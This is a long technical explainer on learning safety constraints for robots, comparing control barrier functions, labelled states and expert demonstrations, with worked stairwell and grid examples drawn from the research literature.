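The braking distance is v² divided by twice the deceleration of 0.5, or simply v², so subtracting it gives h = p − v². This function changes at the rate −v − 2va. Under full braking a = −0.5, so the rate is zero and the condition holds everywhere in the safe set. The two functions are equal exactly when the robot is stationary.

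With a valid h, a controller can act as a filter. At each moment it takes k(x), the action intended for the task, and minimises ‖u − k(x)‖² to find the closest action u that satisfies the barrier condition. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and computers can solve small ones fast enough to control a moving robot.

Training a classifier on positions does not by itself produce a function that meets the condition. The simulated robot of Srinivasan and colleagues avoids this problem because it follows velocity commands instantly, so it can stop anywhere, and h stops changing when it does. For a machine with momentum, the states need to include velocity, and the labels or the training loss must account for what the machine can still do. Checking that the condition holds between the training states is a separate verification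 problem.

### Where the labels come from

People can label things that no instrument measures directly. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers films that a viewer would strongly dislike and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord that would hurt a patient. In these cases, the information about safety comes from the viewer's rating or the patient's response. But such responses, like sensor readings, usually describe only the present state. When a robot is 3 metres from the stairwell and moving too fast, a sensor would not yet register a failure.

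Simulation can show what happens after a given state. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) starts from a handwritten barrier function that is valid but too cautious, and trains a neural network to correct it. In one test, the handwritten function keeps the speed below 2, although the true limit is 3.

During training, the program regularly simulates what would happen next under the current learned rule. If the simulated run breaks the constraint, the program stores the unsafe states as training data and switches to a slower method that plans several steps ahead. When the system gets close to the limit, the program also simulates the ordinary task controller, which is usually unsafe and so produces more failures. This lets Dai and colleagues collect unsafe examples without endangering the real machine, but they need an accurate model of its dynamics.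 If the model overestimates the braking force, the program labels a run safe when it would really end in a crash.

Their loss is also asymmetric, but instead of an infinite penalty, it usually gives errors on unsafe states a weight greater than 1. A separate term penalises the network when a safe training state and its recorded safe action violate the barrier condition. When safe examples greatly outnumber unsafe ones, the network could fit most of the data by calling everything safe, so a third term keeps the correction small.

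Labels can also be computed from the controller. In *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions*, Xiao, Cassandras and Belta (2023) start with a known obstacle shape and a controller that solves a quadratic program at every step. The program includes the barrier condition and the motor limits, which can conflict. They sample states around the obstacle and label each one +1 if the program has a solution there and −1 if it does not.

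The stairwell example shows how this works. Since the motors act on v and not directly on p, the controller applies the barrier condition twice. With α(h) = h, the first application requires p − v ≥ 0. The second requires that p − v does not itself fall too fast, which works out as a deceleration of at least 2v − p. The following table applies this to three states, with maximum braking of 0.5:

| Distance p (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Braking required (m/s²) | Label | Distance needed to stop (m) |
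|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | none | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 | −1 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |

The robot in the last row could stop with 20 centimetres to spare, but this controller's program has no solution, so the state is labelled unsafe. The label therefore depends on the controller as well as the physics, and a different α would move the boundary.

Solving the program once can also label an unsafe state as safe, because the program may have a solution at that state but none at a later state it leads to. For obstacles with awkward shapes, Xiao and colleagues simulate several steps and label the state +1 only if the program has a solution at every step. They used 60 steps for an obstacle made of two overlapping discs, where a robot can get trapped in the notch between them.

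A computer produces the labels, so collecting more of them is easy. For a circular obstacle, the first classifier was trained on 2,000 states and classified 84.9 per cent of the test states correctly. The program had no solution in 6.65 per cent of attempts. Xiao and colleagues then added the learned constraint to the program, used the constrained program to sample new states, and retrained the classifier. After three rounds, accuracy reached 96 per cent, and the program had no solution in 0.04 per cent of further tests. It always had a solution in 20,000 tests at states farther from the obstacle, which are easier. Their proof that the program always keeps a solution requires a classifier with 100 per cent accuracy, which they acknowledge machine learning cannot ensure.

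### Measuring before moving on

All these methods need unsafe examples, whether real, simulated or calculated. A robot can do without them if it can measure how close a state is to being unsafe, and if that measure changes gradually. According to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), research on safe learning and optimisation mostly uses either classifiers or a *Lipschitz constant* L to judge new inputs. L is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance.

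Suppose a robot weighs 100 kilograms and part of the floor may be too weak to hold it. The robot has a sensor that estimates how much weight the floor beneath it can bear. At the door, the estimate is at least 130 kilograms. If the floor's strength changes by at most 20 kilograms per metre, the floor can bear at least 100 kilograms anywhere within 1.5 metres of the door. The robot can drive to the edge of this circle, measure again and extend the safe area from there.

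SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, does the same with noisy measurements. It needs at least one state that is safe to begin with. It models the unknown safety function as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth functions, which yields a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) at each state. With τ for the safety threshold and d(x, x′) for the distance between two states, SafeOpt adds x′ to the safe set if some state x already in the set satisfies

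l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ τ.

SafeOpt samples only inside the safe set. For the next measurement, it considers states that might be best for the task and states that might enlarge the safe set if the measurement turns out well. It picks the one with the widest gap between l and u. If the assumptions hold, every sample is safe with a probability that the user sets in advance, such as 99 per cent. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the algorithm to several safety constraints at once, for tuning a robot's controller.

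SafeOpt can jump from any setting to any other, but a robot on a floor has to drive between places and may get stuck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduces SafeMDP, an algorithm for this problem that adds two requirements. The robot must be able to reach the new state in one step from a state already cleared, and it must have a route back to the cleared states through safe states. A hollow with firm ground fails the second requirement if the robot can roll in but cannot climb out. Turchetta and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on terrain maps, with a rover exploring unknown ground. SafeMDP assumes that the result of every action is known exactly.

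Both guarantees assume that safety changes gradually, which isn't true of the original stairwell. The floor may bear 500 kilograms right up to the edge and nothing beyond it, so no finite L is correct there, and measurements near the edge don't reveal the drop. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge if the safety value can jump like this. A sensor that measures the distance to the edge would restore a gradual signal, because that distance shrinks steadily as the robot approaches.

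This approach also requires knowing the Lipschitz constant L. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that some popular variants compute the safe set without L. Sui and colleagues describe one way to do this, by checking whether the Gaussian process's lower bound for a state is above the threshold. Safety then depends on the smoothness assumptions built into the Gaussian process. Schreiter et al. (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a Gaussian process to classify regions as safe or unsafe, and prove an upper bound on the probability of failure.

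### When every recorded state is safe

Often there are only recordings of safe driving, which cannot rule out the answer that nothing is forbidden. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, solve this by making up unsafe labels. They draw a ball of radius ε around every recorded state and take the union of the balls as the region the data cover. Then they label a ring of states just outside this region as unsafe, and look for the smoothest function h that satisfies three conditions:

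- h is at least γ₁ at the recorded states, except those close to the ring,
- h is at most −γ₂ at points sampled from the ring,
- the barrier condition holds with a margin at each recorded state, using the action the expert took there.

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are small positive margins. The barrier condition also accounts for errors in the dynamics model and in the estimate of the robot's state.

The ring does not actually have to be unsafe. If it is harmless floor, the robot only loses access to that floor and everything beyond it. The method therefore takes the strict approach and forbids everything not demonstrated, except for a small ball around each recorded state. It must assume that these balls are safe. If one of them covers the top stair, the learned set may include that stair.

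Lindemann and colleagues want demonstrations that show how to steer away from danger, even if the expert is inefficient, because such demonstrations make the barrier condition easier to satisfy. The KKT method of the previous section, by contrast, gets the most information from a path that touches the boundary.

Dense coverage matters because all three conditions apply only at sampled points. Suppose h changes by at most 1 per metre and both margins are 0.05. If h = −0.05 at a sampled ring point, h is certain to be negative only within 5 centimetres of that point, so every part of the ring must be within 5 centimetres of a sample. Likewise, h is certain to be positive only within 5 centimetres of a recorded state. If h is steeper, the samples must be closer together. The barrier condition also requires close samples, since the expert's action at one state must also work at the unrecorded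 states nearby.

If the recordings are too sparse, small balls leave gaps. The ring then runs through these gaps and can split the safe set into separate regions that the robot cannot travel between. Larger balls close the gaps, but they may also cover a hazard that the expert drove around.

The function h also needs room to change sign. At a rate of 1 per metre, it takes 10 centimetres to fall from 0.05 to −0.05. The first condition therefore leaves out recorded states close to the ring, which shrinks the guaranteed safe set.

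Constructing a ring around a complicated region is difficult in practice, so Lindemann and colleagues instead relabel states at the edge of the recorded data as unsafe. To find these states, they count how often each state is among the 200 nearest neighbours of the others, and select those with low counts. In their test with a car in the driving simulator CARLA, they chose a cut-off that relabelled 40 per cent of the safe states, although the expert had driven through all of these without trouble.

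The lane-keeping controller was trained on a left turn, then tested on that course and an unfamiliar one. Given the car's exact state, it crashed in one run on the unfamiliar course. The formal guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only states near the training data, and the algorithm accepts a function that satisfies the conditions well enough for the application.

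## How much does one demonstration reveal compared with one label?

One way to compare a demonstration with a label is to count the unsafe sets that remain possible after each. A floor of G cells has 2^G possible unsafe sets, because each cell can be safe or unsafe whatever the others are. If nothing is known about a cell, a correct label on it halves the number of possible sets, which counts as one *bit* of information. If nothing is known about any cell, labelling the whole floor then supplies G bits.

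A demonstration provides information in two ways. First, every cell it visits is safe, so a path through T cells whose safety was not yet known provides T bits, the same as T safe labels. Second, the expert passed up trajectories that score better on its objective, and this provides the remaining bits.

A cheaper trajectory rules out only the unsafe sets that leave every cell on it safe. If it covers T cells, including a start and a goal that we know are safe, there are at most 2^(G−T+2) such sets, as Chou and colleagues calculate, or one in every 2^(T−2). The amount of information therefore depends on how many cells on the trajectory are still open:

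- With seven open cells, as on the straight path to the charger, the trajectory removes 1 candidate in 128 and supplies about 0.01 bits.
- With two open cells, it removes a quarter of the candidates and supplies about 0.4 bits.
- With one open cell, it removes half of the candidates and supplies one bit, the same as a label.

By this count, no single trajectory that scores better than the demonstration can reveal more than a label does. A whole demonstration can still reveal much more than one label, because it visits many cells and many alternative trajectories can score better than it.

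### Four demonstrations on 25 cells

Chou and colleagues counted the possible unsafe sets on a 5 by 5 grid where the true unsafe set is U-shaped. The demonstrator can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and takes the shortest safe path from a start to a goal. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. The table shows how many remain after each demonstration, first using only the fact that the visited cells are safe, and then also using the shorter paths that the demonstrator did not take. The last row is calculated from the other two.

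| Demonstrations so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates left, using visited cells only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Candidates left, using cheaper trajectories too | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| Bits supplied by optimality | 4.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The numbers in the first row are 2¹⁸, 2¹², 2¹⁰ and 2⁸, so the four demonstrations visited 7, 6, 2 and 2 new cells and left 8 unvisited. Optimality then reduces the 256 remaining candidates to 3, a factor of about 85, or log₂(256/3) ≈ 6.4 bits.

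The first demonstration supplied about 11.5 bits, 7 from the cells it visited and 4.5 from the shorter paths it did not take. It was worth at least eleven labels. The third and fourth demonstrations each divided both rows by only four, as two safe labels on the newly visited cells would have. Their optimality added nothing, because the first two demonstrations had already revealed everything that shorter paths could reveal here.

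The three remaining candidates differ in only two cells, at least one of which must be unsafe. At most two labels would identify the correct one. If the first cell labelled is safe, the other must be unsafe, so a second label is needed only if the first cell is unsafe. More demonstrations of shortest paths would not help, because no task on this grid has a shorter path than the demonstrated one that passes through just one of the two cells.

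Without the assumption of optimality, all eight unvisited cells would need labels, so the assumption saves at least six labels. It also identifies the two cells whose safety is still unknown. By this point, 17 of the 25 cells are known to be safe and 6 are guaranteed to be unsafe, so labelling a cell at random would add no information 23 times out of 25.

These figures require every demonstration to be exactly optimal. Chou and colleagues could also list every trajectory better than the demonstrated one on such a small grid, whereas a sampler on a real floor finds only some of them and may leave more candidates. The count also weights compact obstacles and scattered cells equally. If we knew that unsafe cells come in clumps, we would start with fewer candidates, leaving fewer for demonstrations or labels to rule out.

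### Finding an edge along a line

On a continuous floor the number of candidates is infinite, so the comparison has to be about accuracy. Suppose the robot drives along a strip of floor one metre long, which is safe up to an unknown distance θ from the start and unsafe beyond it. We want to locate the edge to within a centimetre. The number of data needed ranges from 1 to about 300:

| Data | Number needed | Main assumptions |
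|---|---|---|
| Labels at random positions | 299 | Positions spread evenly, correct labels, 95% confidence |
| Labels chosen by bisection | 7 | Correct labels, available at any position |
| Labels chosen by someone who knows θ | 2 | She can place them within a centimetre of each other |
| Demonstrations with random goals, θ = 60 cm | 6 | Exact optimality, known cost, 95% confidence |
| One demonstration with a goal beyond the edge | 1 | Exact optimality, known cost |

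The first figure is for a cautious rule, which treats the floor as safe only up to the farthest position labelled safe. The rule misplaces the edge by more than a centimetre only if no label falls in the last centimetre before it. With n labels, the probability of this is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 299.

A rule that puts the edge halfway between the last safe label and the first unsafe one needs only about 150 labels, but about half the time it places the edge too far out, which is a false-safe error. The rule also relies on the positions being evenly spread. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) cites a lower bound of ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) labels for an error of ε with confidence 1 − δ. The bound is 297 labels here, and no method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer if the positions might follow any distribution.

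In bisection, the learner requests a label in the middle of the strip, discards the half that cannot contain the edge, and repeats. After seven labels the remaining interval is 1/128 of a metre, or about 8 millimetres. The advantage over random labelling grows with the accuracy required. According to *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018), reaching an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random labels but only around 10 chosen ones. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that when the learner can only choose among positions that have already been recorded, log₂(m) + 1 requests achieve what m labels would, so 9 requests match 256 labels.

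About half of the positions that bisection tests are beyond the edge. This is harmless in a simulator, but if the robot has to drive to each position to get its label, it will fall several times. A robot that must not fall more than once has to move forward a centimetre at a time, which may take up to 100 labels.

An expert can reveal the edge without any falls. If her task is to stop as close as possible to the far end of the strip, she minimises 1 − x, where x is her final position, and stops at x = θ. The hidden constraint is binding there, as it was at the turning point of the 10-metre detour, so her stopping point gives the edge exactly.

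This works only if her goal is beyond the edge, so that the constraint stops her. If the edge is at 60 centimetres and her goal is at 30, she drives to the goal and stops, which shows only that θ is at least 30 centimetres. With goals spread evenly along the strip, each demonstration has a probability of 1 − θ of reaching the edge. To be 95 per cent sure that at least one reaches it, we need six demonstrations if the edge is at 60 centimetres and 59 if it is at 95 centimetres.

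Comparing one demonstration with 299 labels is also unfair because the expert knows where the edge is, and nobody used that knowledge to choose the labels. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a teacher who knows the edge needs only two labelled examples, one on each side and no farther apart than the permitted error, however small that error is. So most of the demonstration's advantage in this example comes from the expert's knowledge. Unlike the teacher, however, the expert only has to stop in the right place and need not be able to say where the edge is, or even know that anyone is learning from her.

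### How the number of labels grows with the set to be learned

For constraints more complicated than an edge on a line, the number of random labels needed depends on the *VC dimension* d of the hypothesis class, which is the collection of safe sets the learner considers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of states for which the class contains every possible combination of labels. It is 1 for the edge, because a single position can be safe or unsafe, but of two positions, the nearer one cannot be unsafe while the farther one is safe.

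Hanneke proved that the number of labels needed for an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

up to a constant factor. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of labels, while greater confidence adds relatively little. The result covers correct labels on randomly drawn states, and it requires the true safe set to belong to the class. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) regards the question as settled for this case. To reach the bound, Hanneke's algorithm takes a majority vote among many classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. The classical guarantee for a single classifier that fits all the labels is slightly weaker, with d multiplied by log(1/ε).

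The choice of class can matter far more than the choice of algorithm. A grid of G independent cells has a VC dimension of G, because every combination of labels is possible. For the arm with seven joints and ten million cells, a lower bound that Hanneke quotes, (d − 1)/(32ε), gives about 31 million labels for an error of 1 per cent. If the unsafe set is a single box in the seven joint angles, the VC dimension is only 14. The same formula gives 41, which is less than the 456 labels that 99 per cent confidence requires for any constraint. These are minimums, and the true requirement may be several times larger, but knowing the shape still removes the need for millions of labels.

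Knowing the shape also helps with demonstrations. Chou and colleagues could recover a slope limit from one drive over hilly ground because only one number was unknown. But the number of demonstrations needed has no equally simple formula in d and ε, because it also depends on which tasks the expert performs and where the constraint lies, as the random goals on the strip showed.

If the assumed shape is wrong, the learner has to aim for an error within ε of the best set in the class, and the number of labels required can rise steeply. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for labels that are always correct. The classical guarantee requires a number of labels proportional to d/ε², so at ε = 0.01 the factor multiplying d rises from 100 (1/ε) to 10,000 (1/ε²). For some classes, the d/ε² rate cannot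 be improved.

It can be improved when any two sets in the class disagree on at most K states, as they must on a finite grid. Ben-David and colleagues show that the number of labels needed then grows with 1/ε again, multiplied by a factor that includes the cube root of K. Their method stores the label of every state it has seen and uses the fitted set only for the others. On unlabelled states, a robot that fits a box to an L-shaped hazard still makes the errors that the best box would make.

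### Choosing the next demonstration or the next label

The strip showed how much depends on choosing a goal beyond the edge. Qiu and colleagues automate that choice for constraints of unknown shape, in rounds of five steps:

1. Find the tight states of the existing demonstrations. The algorithm sets the hidden constraint's multiplier to zero at one time step and checks whether the KKT conditions can still hold. If they cannot, the state at that step must be on the boundary.
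2. Fit a Gaussian process to the hidden constraint function, using its value of zero and its estimated gradient at the tight states.
3. Draw several sample functions from the Gaussian process. Each one is a boundary that the data allow.
4. On each sampled boundary, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
5. Place a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them should press against that point.

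The fifth step depends on the local shape of the obstacle. Where the obstacle bulges outwards, the start and goal should lie on opposite sides, so the expert has to go round it. To find such points, the algorithm moves slightly inside the supposed obstacle and searches at right angles to the gradient for the nearest positions that are probably safe. Where the boundary curves inwards, it searches along the gradient instead. The algorithm requests demonstrations of both kinds because the true shape is unknown.

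Qiu and colleagues compared this with starts and goals chosen at random, and measured the share of sampled states that each method classified correctly:

| Simulated system | Constraint | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 4 state dimensions | first | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| | second | 100% | 99.12% |
| | third | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, 12 state dimensions | hourglass | 99.19% | 94.23% |
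| Point mass in three dimensions | union of ellipsoids | 99.14% | 97.24% |
| Point mass in two dimensions | rectangle | 97.62% | 96.92% |

For the quadcopter, choosing the tasks cut the error from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent. The gain was smallest for the rectangle, perhaps because a smooth Gaussian process fits sharp corners poorly whatever data it is given. Most of the errors that remained with random tasks were near the obstacle boundaries, where a robot taking short paths will often drive. Qiu and colleagues also report better results for a seven-joint arm, both in simulation and on real hardware, but they give no accuracy figures because seven dimensions are hard to sample.

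The simulated demonstrations came from a solver that knew the true constraint, so they were as close to locally optimal as the solver could make them. The learner also knew the cost function and the dynamics. A human expert would be less exact and might have to refuse some requests, because the algorithm accepts a start or goal with only a 0.55 probability of being safe, and only 0.3 in one of its searches. A refusal would still be informative, since it would label the requested state unsafe.

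When choosing which states to label, the learner also asks where the uncertainty is greatest, but it has more control because it gets an answer about the exact state it picks. With a demonstration, it picks only the start and end, and the expert may take a path that never touches the point of interest. When the path does touch it, the demonstration gives a point on the boundary and the direction the boundary faces there. A label shows only which side of the boundary a state is on, so finding the same point with labels requires bisection.

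Small hazards are also hard to find with chosen labels. Suppose the strip is safe at both ends, with a weak section 2 centimetres wide somewhere between them. Bisection cannot begin until a label hits the weak section, because a safe answer in the middle does not show which half to discard. If positions are chosen at random, it takes about 150 labels to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. *Activized Learning* notes that sets of this kind, with two edges instead of one, are far subtler for active methods, although their VC dimension is only 2. An expert who knows about the weak section will go round it on her first trip if it lies on her shortest route, and her detour reveals that something is there.

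Bisection also depends on correct labels, since one wrong label can make it discard the half that contains the boundary. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, achieves a similar reduction in the number of labels needed, even when they are noisy, by letting the classifier decline to judge uncertain states for a fixed penalty. A robot could treat those states as unsafe, but it would then avoid some harmless floor near the boundary.

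### What the count leaves out

Counting candidates does not account for the effort of collecting each demonstration or label. On the 25-cell grid, the first demonstration is worth recording if it takes less effort than about eleven labels, but the third only if it takes less effort than two. A laser scanner can produce eleven labels with far less effort than one demonstration takes, but large sets of human labels can require a lot of work. Zhu gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled images, which took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years.

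Extracting information from a demonstration also takes computation, to find lower-cost trajectories and to solve the integer programs. For the U-shaped obstacle on a continuous floor, with the simplest possible dynamics, Chou and colleagues report that sampling trajectories took 11.5 minutes and recovering the constraint took another 3. A classifier can use a label without this step.

The largest hidden requirement is prior knowledge. Without a known cost function and known rules of movement, we could not tell that any other path on the grid had a lower cost, so 256 candidates would remain instead of 3. Labels require neither, but learning from a few hundred labels instead of millions requires knowing the rough shape of the unsafe set.

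## Which parts of the safe set can each approach recover at all?

On the 25-cell grid, four demonstrations left three possible unsafe sets, and no further shortest-path demonstration could distinguish them. To find what cannot be learned from each kind of data, this section assumes the data are perfect and unlimited. Either an exactly optimal expert performs every task requested, or a source correctly labels every state it can judge.

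### How deep a proof can reach

In 2018, Chou and colleagues proved a limit for optimal behaviour. Suppose a system moves in discrete steps and its state changes by at most Δx per step. Then every state that demonstrations can prove unsafe lies in the outermost shell of the unsafe set A, the layer of thickness Δx just inside its boundary:

{x in A : −Δx ≤ sd(x, A) ≤ 0}.

Here sd(x, A) is the signed distance from x to the boundary of A, and it is negative when x is inside A. The limit applies when we assume nothing about the shape of A.

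The proof takes a state x that no demonstration has visited and considers the candidate set in which x is safe and every other unvisited state is unsafe. This candidate agrees with all the demonstrations. Under it, every lower-cost trajectory contains an unsafe state unless x is the only unvisited state on that trajectory. So x is guaranteed unsafe only if some lower-cost trajectory consists of x and states already known to be safe. The states just before and after x on that trajectory are then safe and at most one step from x, so x is within Δx of the boundary.

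Suppose the robot moves at most 10 centimetres per step and the stairwell is a rectangle of 2 by 3 metres. The shell, the part of the stairwell within one step of its edge, covers 0.96 of the 6 square metres, or 16 per cent. No number of demonstrations can prove the other 84 per cent unsafe. With steps of 5 centimetres the shell shrinks to 8 per cent, and in continuous time only the boundary remains.

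Not knowing about the middle may be harmless for the same robot, because it cannot jump over the shell. Chou and colleagues showed in 2019 that every unsafe trajectory that starts and ends in the safe set then has at least one state in the shell, so a robot that avoided the whole shell would never reach the middle. But a second robot with a 50-centimetre stride could step over a 10-centimetre shell and land where the map doesn't show whether the floor is safe.

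The expert may not be able to prove the whole shell unsafe either. Suppose she minimises path length and may stand on the rim of the stairwell. She starts on the rim 10 centimetres before a corner and has two steps to reach the rim 10 centimetres past it, on the adjoining side. The only safe way is to step exactly onto the corner, a path of 20 centimetres. Stepping instead to any point inside the stairwell less than 10 centimetres from both ends would make the path shorter. Each such point is the only state on its shorter path that she did not visit, so it must be unsafe. These points form a lens-shaped patch of about 57 square centimetres, which reaches almost 10 centimetres in from both edges.

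The shortest path between two points on the same edge is the straight line along the rim. Stepping into the stairwell makes the path longer, so the recording provides no evidence about what lies past the rim. With this cost function, a state can be proved unsafe only if it is within 10 centimetres of two adjoining edges. The four corner squares that meet this condition make up less than 1 per cent of the stairwell. Chou and colleagues found the same limit with their U-shaped obstacle, where the guaranteed unsafe set could not include the areas near long straight edges.

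Restrictive dynamics shrink the provable part further, because a robot that turns slowly has fewer places where it can leave the demonstrated path for a single state and immediately return.

### Constraints that leave no trace

The same reasoning applies to a long drive. Suppose the expert drives 6 metres in a straight line from the door to a window. No path is shorter, so we can't infer that she rejected a shorter one because it was unsafe. She would have driven the same line whether the floor beside it was solid or had a pit 1 centimetre from her wheels. The recording shows only that the floor under her path is safe.

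Even a path that touches the pit's rim may provide no information about the pit. If the straight line runs along the rim, removing the pit would not let the expert take a shorter path. The pit constraint's multiplier in the KKT conditions can then be zero, in which case the conditions also hold without the pit.

Whether a constraint binds depends on the cost function as well as the route. Suppose a robot has a speed limit of 1 metre per second, and the expert's cost per metre is 1/v + wv², where v is the speed, 1/v is the travel time and wv² is the energy use weighted by w. Without a limit, the speed that minimises this cost is the cube root of 1/(2w).

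If w = 4, the optimal speed without the limit is 0.5 metres per second. The expert drives at that speed whether or not the limit exists, so even a thousand recordings would not reveal it. An expert with w = 1/16 would drive at 2 metres per second without the limit, but drives at exactly 1 with it, and the KKT conditions locate the limit there. A robot that learned from the first expert could exceed the limit on a tighter schedule, because it would have no evidence against driving at 2 metres per second.

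Chou and colleagues propose studying which cost functions reveal more of a constraint. In this example, asking the expert to hurry would be enough.

### What an assumed shape adds

Now suppose we know that the stairwell is a rectangle with its sides parallel to the walls. Two of the two-step recordings, at opposite corners, prove that two patches of 57 square centimetres are unsafe. Such a rectangle contains everything between its opposite corners, so the whole 6 square metres must be unsafe, including the middle.

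The 2019 paper gives the new limit for any assumed form of the unsafe set: demonstrations can prove a state unsafe only if the form would imply it's unsafe once the entire shell was known to be unsafe. If the unsafe set is a single box, an unsafe shell implies that the whole interior is unsafe. If the unsafe set may be any convex shape, every state between two states already proved unsafe must also be unsafe.

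Chou and colleagues also analysed the case where the assumed form is wrong. If the program allows more boxes than the true set needs, the extra boxes can be empty, so the true set is still a candidate and the guarantees remain correct. However, the candidates now classify fewer states the same way. For example, if the program allows two boxes, a small box around each corner patch fits the two recordings, so the floor between the patches is undecided again.

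More demonstrations may resolve this, but only if the program allows at most three boxes. If it allows four, it can never prove the middle unsafe, even if the whole shell is known to be unsafe, because four thin boxes could cover the shell like a picture frame and leave the middle open. Any three boxes that cover all four sides also cover the middle.

Assuming too simple a form for the unsafe set causes false guarantees. For example, an L-shaped hazard needs two boxes, but the program might allow only one. If demonstrations prove that a state near each end of the L is unsafe, the program marks the whole box around those states as unsafe, including the safe floor in the notch. The mistake goes undetected until a demonstration passes through the notch. Then no single box fits the data, and the program has to add a second.

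Chou and colleagues prove that if a program adds boxes only when it cannot fit the data without them, every box it returns overlaps the true unsafe set. If a box missed the set completely, the remaining boxes would fit the data without it, so the program would not have added it.

The U-shaped obstacle, which needs three boxes, shows the trade-off. After the second demonstration, the program used two boxes and wrongly marked some safe floor as unsafe. The third demonstration forced it to add a third box, which removed the error but reduced the area it could guarantee. Some of the U stayed undecided. The paper attributes this to the limits on the robot's steps and the obstacle's shape, so more demonstrations might not have helped.

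The same paper also tested the U-shape with demonstrations between 35 random pairs of starts and goals, instead of the six demonstrations chosen to be informative in the first test. The random demonstrations covered more of the safe set but less of the unsafe set, because many of them never came near the obstacle. More demonstrations would reduce this shortfall in unsafe coverage.

The assumed form matters most when the dynamics leave little freedom. In another simulation, a robot arm pushed a block that had to stay out of a forbidden rectangle. The algorithm could not vary a short piece of the block's path, so it had to rely on whole trajectories, which are less informative. When it assumed that the unsafe set was a single box, it needed just two demonstrations to recover the safe and unsafe sets closely.

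No amount of data can show how many boxes are enough, because there may always be a part of the constraint that no demonstration has reached. Using a known, generous upper limit on the number of boxes keeps the guarantees correct but leaves more of the floor undecided.

### What labels can reach

Labels can cover any state that their source can judge. Someone with a floor plan can label the middle of a stairwell as easily as its rim. A simulator can start the robot at 2 metres per second and label that state unsafe, even if no task required more than 0.5. Learning from labels therefore has no special difficulty with the interiors of unsafe regions or with constraints that never bind.

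Labels are limited instead by what their source can judge. Srinivasan and colleagues use a laser scanner that labels the points where its beams hit an obstacle, so it gets unsafe labels only on the surfaces facing the robot. A robot that labels floor by driving onto it would fall as soon as it crossed the edge. Both sources leave the interior of the unsafe set unlabelled, much as demonstrations do.

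Labels on whole trajectories also limit recovery to the shell. To prove which state of a rejected trajectory is unsafe, we must know that all its other states are safe, so the argument behind the 2018 theorem applies again. But a rejected trajectory does not have to be shorter than another path. It can cross a straight edge and return, so rejected trajectories can prove that parts of the shell are unsafe where shortest paths cannot.

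Where there are no labels, the classifier's output depends entirely on its assumptions. With the Gaussian kernel, h(x) is a constant b plus a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training states. If the width σ is 0.5 metres, the similarity at a distance of 1.5 metres is exp(−9), or about 0.0001. A few metres from the nearest label, h(x) is therefore almost equal to b. If b is positive, the classifier classifies the whole of an unlabelled room as safe, even if it contains a second stairwell.

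Other assumptions, such as a Lipschitz constant or a box-shaped unsafe set, extend the labels to unlabelled states differently and fail in different ways. With labels, unlike with optimal behaviour, we can replace the assumption with evidence by labelling the doubtful state, as long as some source can judge it.

### The crash and the point of no return

According to the 2019 paper, every safe state can be learned from demonstrations because some safe demonstration passes through it. This is true for a robot that can stop and turn at will, but not for a car.

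Suppose a car drives towards a wall and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. Its state is its distance p from the wall and its speed v, and the constraint is that it must not hit the wall. When the car is 30 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second, it has not hit the wall, so the state obeys the constraint. But the car needs at least v²/10, or 40 metres, to stop, so it can no longer avoid the wall. No safe demonstration can therefore include this state.

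In control engineering, the *failure set* contains the states in which failure has already occurred, which for the car means p = 0. The *backward reachable tube* also contains the states from which failure has become inevitable, meaning every state with p less than v²/10. A sensor that labels present collisions marks the failure set, while a competent driver stays out of the whole tube.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, ask whether inverse constraint learning recovers the failure set or the backward reachable tube. They first prove that an expert told to avoid the failure set has the same optimal behaviours as one told to avoid the tube. Entering the tube makes failure inevitable, so an expert who never fails must have stayed out of it. The failure set is part of the tube, so an expert who avoids the tube also never fails.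 It is therefore impossible to tell from recordings of an optimal expert which set the expert was told to avoid.

The second proof concerns a method that Kim and colleagues introduced. It trains a policy to earn reward, then trains a classifier to tell the policy's states from the expert's, and repeats both steps with the classifier as the new constraint. In the first round there is no constraint yet. For a perfectly trained classifier, the score of a state s is

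c(s) = log(ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. The expert never visits the tube, so ρ_expert is zero and the score is infinite there. Outside the tube the score is finite. The states with infinite scores are therefore exactly the tube.

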